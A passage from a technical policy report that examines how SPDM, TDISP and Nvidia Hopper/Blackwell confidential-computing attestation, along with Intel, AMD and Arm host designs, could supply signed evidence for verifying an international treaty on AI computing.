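| ATS bit | Whether the device keeps its own copies of address translations |
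| PRS bit | Whether the device can ask the host to load missing pages of memory |
| MSI-X control | How the device sends interrupts |
| LNR control | A notification feature that PCI Express has since dropped |
| TPH control | Hints about where to cache data |
| Memory ranges and their count | Which parts of the device's memory the host can address, and which of them are protected |
| Device-specific information and its length | Whatever the maker chooses to include |

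None of the report's defined fields describes the work a chip has done, the amount of computation or the chip's location. The addresses in the report are memory addresses. Of the five treaty claims, the report bears directly only on the one about firmware and settings. It covers a small part of that claim, namely whether firmware can change during a job and which optional features are on. The firmware hash and the chip's identity come from SPDM.

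TDISP comes slightly closer to showing how many chips are working together. It has an optional message, BIND_P2P_STREAM_REQUEST, that sets up a direct encrypted stream between two devices, and a record of these streams would show which chips could exchange data. However, TDISP's device interface report has no field for such a record, and Intel's 2023 design doesn't support direct streams. A virtual machine can count the interfaces it has accepted, but a large training run spans many machines, and AI chips often exchange data over links other than PCI Express.

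The report's device-specific field could hold almost anything, including a running count of operations. Intel's TSM ignores its contents and passes them to the virtual machine. On the five-step scale, using the field would require a profile and new firmware but no new protocol. However, it is a poor place for treaty data, because the virtual machine normally reads the report before the job starts, when there is nothing to count. The report also travels in the encrypted session without its own signature, so, like other vendor-defined SPDM messages, it would not convince a third party. A signed SPDM measurement would be a better way to report the count. TDISP also has an optional vendor-defined request, but Intel's host doesn't support it.

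### What an inspector could conclude

When the steps succeed, the virtual machine has good evidence that a particular interface is locked to it over a protected link. Intel's first security principle is that only the owner of a virtual machine can decide which device interfaces are trustworthy. That suits a hospital renting a cloud machine, but in an inspection the virtual machine belongs to the inspected state, which could cheat by writing it to accept any device with any firmware.

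She can't rely on the device alone either. Because Intel's host doesn't authenticate itself, the device has no standard proof that it is connected to a genuine confidential virtual machine. Any computer that follows the protocol should be able to lock an interface and start it. The evidence for the pairing has to come from the processor's side, as a signed report on the virtual machine and its software. She would also need to confirm, by examining that software, that it checks the device properly and includes the result in what it reports.

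Operators do not have to use TDISP. Under the protocol, an interface can remain in CONFIG_UNLOCKED and serve an ordinary virtual machine, which many customers will want. A treaty that required protected mode would need a way to detect time spent outside it. New firmware could perhaps prevent the device from working outside protected mode, but TDISP does not require this.

### Flaws in the link encryption

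On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three weaknesses in IDE that four Intel employees had found. They are errors in the standard itself, so a device that follows it exactly could still have them. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes all three to insufficient guidance in the specification.

One weakness lets an attacker reorder encrypted packets without detection, so the receiver acts on old data. Another arises when a request times out and the device reuses the request's identifying tag, because a late reply can then reach the wrong recipient. The last arises when a device passes from one virtual machine to another without fully clearing the link or changing its keys, because writes left over from the old owner can then take effect for the new one. PCI-SIG acknowledged that the flaws could let an attacker breach isolation between trusted execution environments on systems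 using IDE and TDISP, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security flaws, described the remedy in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). PCI-SIG issued an erratum to PCI Express 6.0 and drafted a further change for versions 6.5 and 7.1, which makers can also apply to systems based on version 5. The centre expected updates to both firmware and hardware. Of the 25 organisations it listed, Intel and AMD reported affected products, four including Nvidia reported none, and the other 19, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had no recorded answer. Intel (2025) advised customers to follow its guidance and, as an extra precaution against one of the flaws, to install the first production release of TDX Connect, which was not yet available.

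All three flaws score 1.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attack is complex and requires privileged access to the machine. A state under inspection already has that access, so the low score is less reassuring for a treaty than for a cloud customer. A cheating state would still gain little, because the flaws concern data on the link, and nothing in the advisories suggests that they expose the chip's private key or let anyone forge a signed measurement. The flaws would matter more if the virtual machine kept the record of what the chip computed, since that record depends on data that crossed the link.

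An inspector would also want to know which chips have the correction, but the interface report has no field for this. If the maker fixed the problem in firmware, she could tell from the firmware hash or security version number, provided the maker's reference values identify the corrected versions. If the fix needed new silicon, she would have to rely on the model named in the chip's certificate.

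### Access to the standard

DMTF publishes SPDM openly, but PCI-SIG keeps the full PCI Express text, including IDE and TDISP, on a members' website, to which the references in Intel's guide point. Outsiders have to rely on secondary sources, chiefly Intel's guide, the TDISP and IDE_KM sample code that DMTF hosts, and the Linux kernel's source code. Intel also offers the *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, which tests whether a device's SPDM, IDE and TDISP messages work with Intel's components.

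These sources are enough to work out what the protocol can carry, but they are a weak basis for a legal obligation. Intel's guide fills several gaps in the standard. For example, it notes that the standard doesn't explicitly say whether ordinary interrupts are allowed in the unlocked and error states, and concludes that they must be. Another company could interpret the omission differently. An inspector who accused a state of breaking a rule would need the rule's exact wording, and so would the state defending itself.

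A treaty body could try to join PCI-SIG or negotiate a licence for the relevant chapters. It would then need to establish whether it could show the text to every party's inspectors and to any tribunal hearing a dispute. It would also need to specify which version it relied on, because PCI-SIG can amend the standard without consulting governments and Intel's 2023 design accepts only TDISP 1.0. Alternatively, the treaty could write its requirements in terms of SPDM, which anyone can read, and mention TDISP only where the link between processor and device matters.

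## Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell

Verifiers of a treaty on AI computing would probably first encounter SPDM on Nvidia's data-centre chips, because Nvidia has sold millions of them and they already sign reports on their own state. Nvidia's newer chips also have hardware for TDISP, but public evidence up to mid-2026 shows no working setup that uses it.

Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. Hopper introduced a confidential mode, in which the chip runs computations for a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the data passing between them. The operator decides whether to use it. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) explains that an H100 enters or leaves the mode only on a privileged command from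 the host.

### How outsiders traced a closed system

Nvidia publishes overviews of confidential mode but keeps most of the firmware closed. The fullest outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University that appeared at MLSys 2026. The researchers assigned one H100 in a server with AMD processors to a confidential virtual machine and recorded the communication between the software and the chip.

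Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, so the researchers could add their own logging to it. CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU, is closed-source, so they loaded an altered copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, and watched which keys it used. They then compared their observations with Nvidia's patents. Their conference slides describe the approach as "infer the unknown from the known".

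The method gives direct evidence about the messages between the driver and the chip, but the researchers had to infer what happens inside the chip. The account below is therefore more reliable on the session and the certificates than on which part of the chip does what.

### One attestation from start to finish

At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret Device Identity Key into each chip's fuses, tiny circuits that can be set only once. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) states that the key never reaches software, firmware or the host machine.

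When the machine starts, each processor on the chip checks the firmware of the next one before letting it run. Some boards carry a separate Microchip security controller, which checks the firmware of the chip's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's read-only code checks the same firmware again. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, comes next, and the Secure Processor (SEC2), which Nvidia designed for confidential mode, comes last. Gu and colleagues take this order from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's forum, and they could observe the driver triggering the step from FSP to GSP.

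The GSP's firmware comes with the driver. The driver copies two images into ordinary memory, where the operator could tamper with them, and gives the FSP the smaller one's location, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that image into the chip, checks Nvidia's signature and runs it. The small image then loads and checks the large one. An operator who alters either image can stop the chip from starting, but can't get the altered code to run without Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the check.

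Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). In TDISP this protection is optional, and the virtual machine has to check that it is enabled. On Hopper and Blackwell, a measurement taken at start-up should still describe the loaded firmware weeks later, but it can't reveal whether the running code has been compromised.

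The driver, as requester, then opens an SPDM session with a responder in the GSP. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it.

| Part of the chip | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), fault reports (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Work and data from user programs and the kernel driver (4), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
| Eight copy engines, which move bulk data | One key for each direction, for user programs and for the kernel driver (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |
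| **Total** | | **44** |

On Hopper, the driver inside the virtual machine opens the session, whereas under TDISP the host's security manager does. TDISP also has hardware encrypt the PCI Express link, but Hopper leaves the link unencrypted. Instead, software encrypts or signs each item and places it in a bounce buffer, and the part of the chip that fetches the item decrypts it or checks its signature with the matching key.

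If the driver shuts down, it destroys the session's keys. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns that the chip cannot open another session until a reset has wiped it. Inspection software should therefore request reports through the running driver, because starting a new session would end any training run using the chip.

A program inside the virtual machine, called the verifier, now collects five certificates. The top one is Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. Below it are certificates for the chip's model, the Nvidia authority that provisions chips, this chip's identity key, and the attestation key that signs reports. The chip supplies the last two, and the driver supplies the rest. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

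The attestation key is not in the fuses. The chip computes it from the fused secret and from measurements of its firmware:

attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Changing the measured firmware changes the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the new attestation key, so the chip keeps one identity through its updates. DMTF calls this the alias model. A treaty's registry of chips should record the identity certificate, because the attestation certificate will change. An update could probably also move the attestation key to a quantum-resistant algorithm, but the identity key that signs its certificate would stay the same, because Nvidia burned it into the chip.

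The verifier checks the signatures from the identity certificate up to the root, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia would revoke a chip's certificate if its key leaked. A full check therefore needs a response from Nvidia at the time of verification, which a state that distrusts Nvidia may not accept.

Next the verifier fetches the report, which is signed with the attestation key. It holds 64 measurement records and a block of Nvidia's own data. Each record contains a format code, a size and a hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration. This is nearly the layout of an SPDM measurement block, so the report looks like SPDM's signed measurements reply, with Nvidia's data in the optional extra field, although Gu and colleagues don't identify it as such. They describe all 64 values as hashes and mention nothing that corresponds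 to SPDM's device-mode block or its structured manifest, the two features that a treaty could use most easily.

Nvidia's own data identify the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference files, which Nvidia calls Reference Integrity Manifests. It checks each file's signature and certificate chain, again with its own copy of the root, and combines the allowed values into one list. It then compares the report's measurements with the list. If any measurement doesn't match, it concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

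The report determines which reference files apply, so old firmware can pass as long as Nvidia still vouches for it. A treaty would therefore need its own list of acceptable versions. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, however, the company does not support downgrading Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

### Who sees the result

After a successful check, the user can set a bit that marks the GPU as ready, and the driver then accepts work. This bit is weak evidence to anyone else that the check succeeded. Nvidia (2025) explains in its August release notes that its attestation software can set the bit, or the user can set it by hand. In an inspection, the user would be the inspected state, which could set the bit without checking anything.

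Nvidia also runs a Remote Attestation Service, which takes the GPU's report and the processor's evidence about the virtual machine, compares both with reference values and issues a signed result. This suits a customer who wants to release a decryption key only to a machine that has passed. An inspector could accept the same result if she trusted Nvidia's service. Otherwise she would need the raw report and certificates, with her own nonce in the signed request, to repeat the comparison on her own computer. She would still depend on Nvidia for the reference files and for notice of revoked certificates.

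Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, before a customer sends any secrets. A treaty would instead need reports at intervals over years, including from chips that are idle or in ordinary mode when a report is due. Chips could in principle sign reports in ordinary mode, because SPDM doesn't require encrypted traffic for signed measurements, but the attestation that Gu and colleagues traced ran entirely in confidential mode.

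### What the closed firmware hides

The researchers also tested how well confidential mode blocks the host's access to the GPU. A GPU exposes its control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings and status, through a 16-megabyte window called BAR0. Their program simulated an attacker on the host by reading the whole window four bytes at a time, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

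| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure doesn't measure how much Nvidia hid, because most of those addresses returned errors even in ordinary mode. A better measure is the number of addresses that returned a real value, which fell by more than 99%, from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential mode. A zero could mean either a hidden register or an address with nothing behind it. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could still write to. Nvidia has not explained what the 1,042 exposed registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to.

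The researchers then traced six routes that data take between the virtual machine and the chip. Nvidia protects most of the data, but not always the information that coordinates the transfers. For example, it encrypts the driver's commands to the GSP but leaves the command queue's bookkeeping data readable, so the host could watch the pattern of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. The signal that a memory wipe has finished is also unprotected. The researchers reported these findings to Nvidia.

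A state under inspection has little use for the leaks, because the data are its own. The weak protection of the command queue is more relevant. If a treaty relied on software in the virtual machine to log what the chip had done, an operator who could drop or repeat commands from outside might make the log inaccurate. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack.

Gu and colleagues could not answer several questions because the firmware is closed. CUDA launches programs and moves user data without involving the kernel driver, so they could only infer how it protects them. They could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up, or establish which processor makes the attestation report. In a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, the speakers said it was the FSP, but in Nvidia's patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues favour SEC2 and argue that the difference doesn't matter for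 security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But their account leaves unexplained why the identity certificate is tied to the GSP's read-only code if only SEC2 can access the identity key.

A cloud customer can probably ignore that, but an inspector who has to judge whether a chip could sign a false report would want to know exactly which code can use the signing key. She would also want a list of what each of the 64 records measures, which the study does not give. The study excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the wiring, the kind of attacker Scher and Thiergart had in mind for a treaty.

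### Blackwell and the wait for TDISP

Blackwell has the hardware for TDISP and IDE, though Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any PCI Express switch between the GPU and the processor must also support the encrypted link. Even so, Nvidia's August 2025 release notes describe the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, as using a bounce buffer, with one GPU per virtual machine.

Nvidia's 2026 documentation covers groups of GPUs but still gives no sign that TDISP is in use. The *Release Notes* for Nvidia's Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested combination of hardware and software for protected AI work, cover the B200 both singly and in groups. The supported hosts are AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. The notes do not mention TDISP. Emerald Rapids predates Xeon 6, the generation in which Intel added TDISP support, so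 at least those hosts must be using something else. A draft of the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 adds the B300, also singly and in groups.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran B200s with driver version 595 on a Xeon 6 host, whose processor, at least, should support TDISP. While 8.25 GiB of data moved out of a GPU, they counted 17,505 calls to the software that decrypts it, averaging about 517 kilobytes each, the size of one bounce buffer. With TDISP and IDE, the link hardware would have decrypted the data without these calls.

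Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the release notes for driver version 590, which limit both Hopper and Blackwell to bounce buffers. They add that Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, contains the first general support for PCI Express link encryption and device authentication, and that later versions will add more. The missing pieces therefore seem to be in software, and updates could bring TDISP to Blackwell. Until then, no documented combination of Nvidia GPU and host runs TDISP, so an inspector cannot get a TDISP interface report. None of these documents covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

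### Groups of chips

Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection, and through switches called NVSwitches. Hopper supports this with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine. Traffic over PCI Express still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. Nvidia states in its announcement of the mode that attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

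Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, though Nvidia took some time to enable it. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink on driver 590. By 2026 Nvidia supported confidential mode across up to eight B200s or B300s. Nvidia requires every GPU in the host to be in confidential mode, and a group of GPUs must be assigned to a single virtual machine.

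Eight GPUs is far fewer than the thousands in a large training run. Runs of that size depend on network cards that read GPU memory directly, a technique Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. In 2025, Nvidia listed this technique as incompatible with confidential mode. Machines can still exchange data through the processor's memory, but more slowly. Confidential mode, as documented, is therefore much better suited to serving a model to users from one machine than to the training runs that would be most important to check under a treaty.

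SPDM is also used in some of the equipment that connects machines. Nvidia has an attestation guide for its network cards and data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The guide's glossary defines SPDM and DICE, a Trusted Computing Group method for giving a device an identity that depends on its firmware. Signed reports from network devices might help an inspector map which machines can work together, but a report on a network card's firmware doesn't show what the card is connected to.

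### What confidential mode costs

If a treaty required chips to run in confidential mode, the inspected state would lose computing power. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, published the most careful public measurement of this loss for Blackwell in June 2026. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and the use of a protected virtual machine. They restarted the machine before each measurement because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state, which made a 2% overhead appear to be 16%.

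| Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Generating text on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Generating text on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Generating text with poorly configured software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The slowdown in confidential mode comes almost entirely from communication. Each time the processor launches a program on the GPU, the command crosses an encrypted channel, so the launch takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid ran a synthetic test that imitated a model producing text, with about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when they recorded the whole step in advance and launched it once. This explains the gap between tuned and untuned software, which an operator can close without new hardware.

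The bounce buffer limits transfers over the PCI Express link to about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU's SPDM session, and more threads don't help. TDISP should remove that limit. It would help less with training, where Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which doesn't use that link.

Nvidia tested eight-GPU B300 hardware with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss over its 14 tests was about 3.9%, so the company's headline figure of 98% of normal performance describes the better results. The two benchmarks gave fairly similar results for text generation, although both companies presumably prefer a low number.

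The training figure matters more for a treaty, but it is also less certain. If it held at scale, a state that trained on 100,000 chips in confidential mode would lose the work of 10,000 to 13,000 of them. Some governments might accept that loss for the sake of an agreement, while others would see a reason to keep chips out of confidential mode. But Asad and Grunseid measured only one server. They did not test traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect, and the loss in a large run could be considerably higher. They also left out the time attestation takes.

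A treaty that needed only signed reports, not encrypted data, could avoid most of this overhead. Nvidia would need to confirm whether its firmware allows that.

### Export models

The chips Nvidia sold to China would be among the first an American inspector wanted to check. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list minimum firmware versions for confidential mode on the H800 and H20, as well as the H100 and H200. Nvidia slowed the H800 and H20 to comply with export rules but evidently kept their security features. An H800 in a Chinese data centre should therefore be able to produce the same kind of attestation report as an H100, if its operator has installed the right firmware and has a suitable host processor.

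It is less clear whether later export models support confidential mode. Nvidia's April 2026 driver notes list the RTX 6000D and a variant of the H20 among the GPUs that an operator can assign to an ordinary virtual machine, but that isn't evidence of confidential mode. The 2026 notes for confidential containers list neither model. A treaty body would have to check each model against the compatibility matrix, or ask Nvidia, before requiring reports from all of them. It would also have to deal with chips designed by Chinese companies, which Nvidia's certificates don't cover.

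### Which treaty claims a report supports

Nvidia's reports bear on the five treaty claims very unevenly.

| Claim | What a Hopper or Blackwell report shows today | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist | A genuine Nvidia chip with a particular identity key produced the report | Chips that nobody has declared |
| What firmware and settings they run | The chip's measurements match values that Nvidia has endorsed | What each hash covers, and what the chip did before or after confidential mode |
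| Where they are | Nothing | The whole claim; Nvidia's separate location software works on top of attestation |
| How many work together | On Hopper, the configuration of up to eight GPUs and their switches in one machine | Links between machines |
| What they have computed | Nothing | The whole claim |

The claim about firmware and settings is the best supported. The reports, certificates and reference files for it already exist, so it rates as needing nothing new on the five-step scale if the inspector accepts Nvidia's judgement. The inspector also gets a fairly clear answer about debugging, because a GPU in Nvidia's developer mode fails attestation. A profile would still have to specify which firmware versions are acceptable, how often chips must report, and what happens when the operator switches confidential mode off.

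The fused key provides the identification that Harack and colleagues wanted from a chip registry, at least for chips that their owners present. An inspector could collect each chip's identity certificate once and later confirm that the same chip was still responding.

The amount of computation is harder to add than the table suggests, because confidential mode also blocks the usual ways of observing a GPU from outside. Host software reads zeros from nearly all the control registers. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tools are designed to stop tracing GPU work in this mode to keep protected data from leaking. A trustworthy count would therefore have to come from Nvidia's signed firmware, which would put it in one of the 64 measurement records or in the extra data beside them.

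## Intel, AMD and Arm processors as hosts

On Nvidia's current systems, the driver inside the virtual machine opens the SPDM session and can fetch the GPU's signed report itself. Under TDISP, the host processor's TEE security manager (TSM) would be the requester instead. The GPU's evidence would then pass through a component that the processor's maker designed, and an inspector would depend on what that component keeps and passes on.

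Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed a TSM. The designs differ in what the TSM is and how the evidence gets from it to the virtual machine.

### Intel TDX Connect

*Software Enabling for Intel TDX in Support of TEE-I/O* (Intel, 2022) splits the TSM's work between two programs. The TDX module, Intel's own software, runs in a protected mode of the processor and manages the confidential virtual machines. The TDX Provision Agent, a small helper virtual machine, acts as SPDM requester, opening the session and collecting the device's certificates and measurements. The agent passes the session keys and a hash of the device information to the TDX module, and gives the certificates and measurements themselves to the hypervisor.

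The customer's virtual machine later gets this evidence from the hypervisor, which it does not trust, so it hashes the evidence and checks with the TDX module whether the result matches the agent's hash. A match shows that the operator hasn't changed the evidence along the way.

Intel wants the virtual machine to check four things before it accepts a device: that the device's identity and measurements are acceptable, that the TSM authenticated that same identity when it opened the session, that the TDX module set all the keys for the encrypted link, and that the hypervisor has configured the device and mapped it into memory as expected. The virtual machine can use the TDX module to check the session and the keys, and the interface report helps it check the mapping. The owner of the virtual machine has to decide which identities and measurements are acceptable.

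Intel seems to have since simplified this arrangement. *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, has the TDX module manage SPDM and IDE through new "Extensions" and does not mention a separate agent. Linux developers also want to update the TDX module while a machine is running, according to a 2026 review thread, *coco/tdx-host*. A treaty's list of approved firmware would therefore have to cover the TDX module as well as the AI chip's firmware.

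### AMD SEV-TIO

AMD gives the job to separate hardware. In its white paper on SEV-TIO, which extends its confidential virtual machines to devices, AMD (2023) makes the AMD Secure Processor the TSM. This small processor sits on the same chip as the main one and runs its own firmware. It negotiates and holds the session keys. It also writes the SPDM requests, which the host's software delivers. (The paper calls the Secure Processor a "responder" at one point, but the message diagram shows it making the requests.)

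The virtual machine gets the device's certificate chain, measurements and interface report from the Secure Processor through a cryptographically protected channel. AMD lets the owner choose whether the virtual machine checks the certificates against its own list of trusted roots or leaves the decision to a remote party with authority to approve devices. AMD presumably had a customer's own approval service in mind, but an inspectorate could fill the same role.

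The virtual machine must also confirm that the hypervisor mapped the device's registers correctly. AMD's examples of a bad mapping include ranges that are out of order, have gaps or lead to another device. If the mapping is right, the virtual machine has the Secure Processor mark the mapped pages as validated, and any later change to the mapping by the hypervisor causes an error. Finally, the virtual machine sets the privilege level at which the device may use its private memory.

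In AMD's Linux driver, the command that connects a device includes the number of the certificate slot to use for the session, as the code in Williams's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* shows. Intel's 2023 design always uses the first slot. On an AMD host, the session could therefore rely on a certificate chain that a treaty body had placed in a spare slot, which matters to a state that distrusts the chip's maker.

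### Arm's confidential compute architecture

Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which decide whether to build its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) into their processors. The TSM in CCA is the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). A realm is Arm's term for a confidential virtual machine. Like Intel's module, the RMM is software that runs in a protected processor mode. It acts as the requester and holds the keys.

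A set of Linux patches by an Arm engineer, Aneesh Kumar K.V (2026), gives the clearest account of the virtual machine's side. The host keeps copies of the device's evidence. The virtual machine fetches these copies, asks the RMM for digests of the certificates, the measurements, the interface report and SPDM's opening messages, and checks the copies against the digests. It can also request fresh measurements. After checking the memory mappings against the interface report, it moves the device to the running state and turns on direct memory access. A matching digest proves only that the host passed on what the RMM received, so the owner still has to compare the measurements with reference values.

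The opening messages are a useful addition because a remote verifier needs them to check the device's signature. The patches follow a beta version of the RMM specification, so Arm may still change the details.

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted component | TDX module, software in a protected processor mode | AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor with its own firmware | Realm Management Monitor, software in a protected processor mode |
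| Evidence reaching the virtual machine | Certificates and measurements from the hypervisor, checked against a hash in the module; interface report | Certificates, measurements and interface report from the Secure Processor | Certificates, opening messages, measurements and interface report from the host, checked against the RMM's digests |
| Processor generations | Xeon 6 | None named in AMD's paper or patches | None named in Arm's patches; depends on the companies that build the chips |
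| Mainline Linux, mid-2026 | Link encryption under review | Link encryption included; support inside the virtual machine under review | Support inside the virtual machine in its fourth draft |

By mid-2026, the mainline Linux kernel did not fully support TDISP on Intel, AMD or Arm processors. An operator who wanted a full TDISP setup at the end of that year would probably have needed the processor maker's own development code. AMD publishes its code, and *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) describes using it with test devices.

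### One Linux layer over three designs

In Linux, Intel, AMD and Arm share a layer called PCI/TSM, which handles the parts of TDISP that are the same on every platform and calls the maker's driver for the rest. Developers from the three companies agreed on its core, and developers for RISC-V, an open processor standard, are also taking part.

On the host, the layer connects the TSM to a device and sets up link encryption. In the virtual machine, it will lock a device, check it and accept it. When a virtual machine needs something from the TSM, the host's kernel passes the request along without interpreting it, since the virtual machine has no reason to trust the host. According to the Linux kernel's commit log, however, the kernel allows only certain categories of request and blocks the rest by default, so a treaty body that wanted a new kind of request might need the kernel's maintainers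 to allow it.

Kardashevskiy sets out four phases of work.

| Phase | What it adds | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device authentication and link encryption on the host | In Linux 6.19 for AMD; Intel's version under review |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device from inside the virtual machine | AMD's and Arm's patches under review |
| 3 | Direct access between the device and private memory | Under development |
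| 4 | Certificates and measurements for attestation | Shared interface under review |

Linux's maintainers merged the common layer in December 2025, for version 6.19. Three makers had working drivers by then, but the merge included only AMD's, along with skeleton functions for the second phase. Version 7.0 brought little for devices, as Williams's update only made room for larger signed reports from processors. Xu aimed to get Intel's link encryption into version 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". A placeholder device for the TDX module reached the kernel's staging branch for Intel code in May 2026, as Gao (2026) records, but reviewers were still discussing the patch series in July. As of the fifth release candidate for version 7.2, the common layer's main file had not changed since November 2025, so it still lacked the virtual machine's operations.

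The order of the phases matters to an inspector because attestation comes last. AMD's patches for the second phase let an administrator lock and accept a device with two short commands, before Linux has any standard way to show the virtual machine the device's certificates and measurements. Until it does, a device accepted on an AMD host has not necessarily been checked.

The layer also can't replace the processor makers' own components. According to Williams, only one processor architecture has a published way for an operating system to set the link's keys itself. Two governments that read all of Linux's code would still have to rely on firmware from Intel, AMD or an Arm chip maker for the encrypted link.

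### Which signed evidence leaves the host

In mid-2026, mainline Linux had no standard way for an outside verifier to get a device's signed SPDM message from a TSM. It had a status file named "authenticated", which shows whether the TSM has connected to the device. The operator's kernel writes that file and nothing signs it, so an inspector who distrusts the operator cannot rely on it.

The developers plan to pass on the original evidence. *PCI device authentication & encryption* (Kardashevskiy and Poirier, 2025) revisited an earlier agreement to send it to ordinary programs through netlink, a standard Linux channel between the kernel and other software. Williams, who maintains the PCI/TSM layer, wrote in a February 2026 review that one interface should carry the certificate chain, the SPDM transcript and the measurements, whether or not a TSM is involved. With a complete transcript, an inspector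 could check the chip's signature on her own computer. In June 2026, Williams described an interface that keeps copies of the evidence on the host and uses them to answer the virtual machine's requests. The proposed code distinguishes between Intel, AMD and Arm, but Williams thought only AMD's commands for turning direct memory access on and off were unique.

The TSM may have no signature to pass on, however. SPDM lets a requester ask for measurements without one, and an encrypted session already assures the TSM that the reply came from the device. Neither Intel's nor AMD's paper specifies whether the TSM asks for a signature and keeps it. If it doesn't, the inspector gets only an unsigned list of hashes. As the requester, the TSM also normally chooses the nonce, so even a signed reply would not prove to the inspector that the measurements are recent unless the interface accepted a nonce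 from her.

Linux could avoid the TSM by communicating with the device directly. In *Rust implementation of SPDM*, Francis (2026) proposes a kernel component that acts as the SPDM requester. An earlier draft gave the evidence to other programs and let them supply a nonce, which is almost exactly what an inspector needs. Francis left both features out of the May 2026 version to keep it small, and plans to restore them once the shared interface is ready. In June, Francis was still asking how to fit the component into the common layer, which accepted only devices that support link encryption or TDISP.

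But Williams describes Linux's own SPDM session and the TSM's as mutually exclusive, so a device can't use both routes at once. If an operator ended the TSM's session so that Linux could query the chip, any protected job on it would stop. Daily reports by the Linux route would therefore interrupt protected jobs every day. A chip in ordinary mode has no TSM session, so the Linux route suits chips that only need their identity and firmware verified.

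### Using the processor's signature instead

The inspector can also get a signed account from the host. A confidential virtual machine can ask its processor for a signed report on its own software, and the request can include up to 64 bytes of the caller's data, as the Linux kernel's *configfs tsm report* documents. That is the size of a SHA-512 hash. Suppose the inspector has approved the software in the virtual machine and sends a nonce *n*. The software collects the device's certificates *C*, measurements *M* and interface report *I*, checks them with the TSM and computes

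*r* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *C* ‖ *M* ‖ *I*)

The processor then signs a report containing *r* and a measurement of the virtual machine's software. The inspector receives *C*, *M* and *I* with the report, recomputes *r*, checks the processor's signature and compares the software measurement with the version she approved. If everything matches, the approved software had this evidence after she sent *n*. The evidence could still be an old copy, so the software has to fetch fresh measurements first.

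This scheme is an inference from what the interfaces can carry. It needs no new protocol, but the inspector has to rely on the host's report about the chip. She has to trust that the processor maker's TSM authenticated the device and that no physical attack has exposed the processor's signing key. The device's part of the evidence follows SPDM on every host, but each processor maker uses its own report format and certificate chain. An inspector checking one GPU model in Intel, AMD and Arm servers would therefore need three sets of software and reference values for the hosts and one for the GPU.

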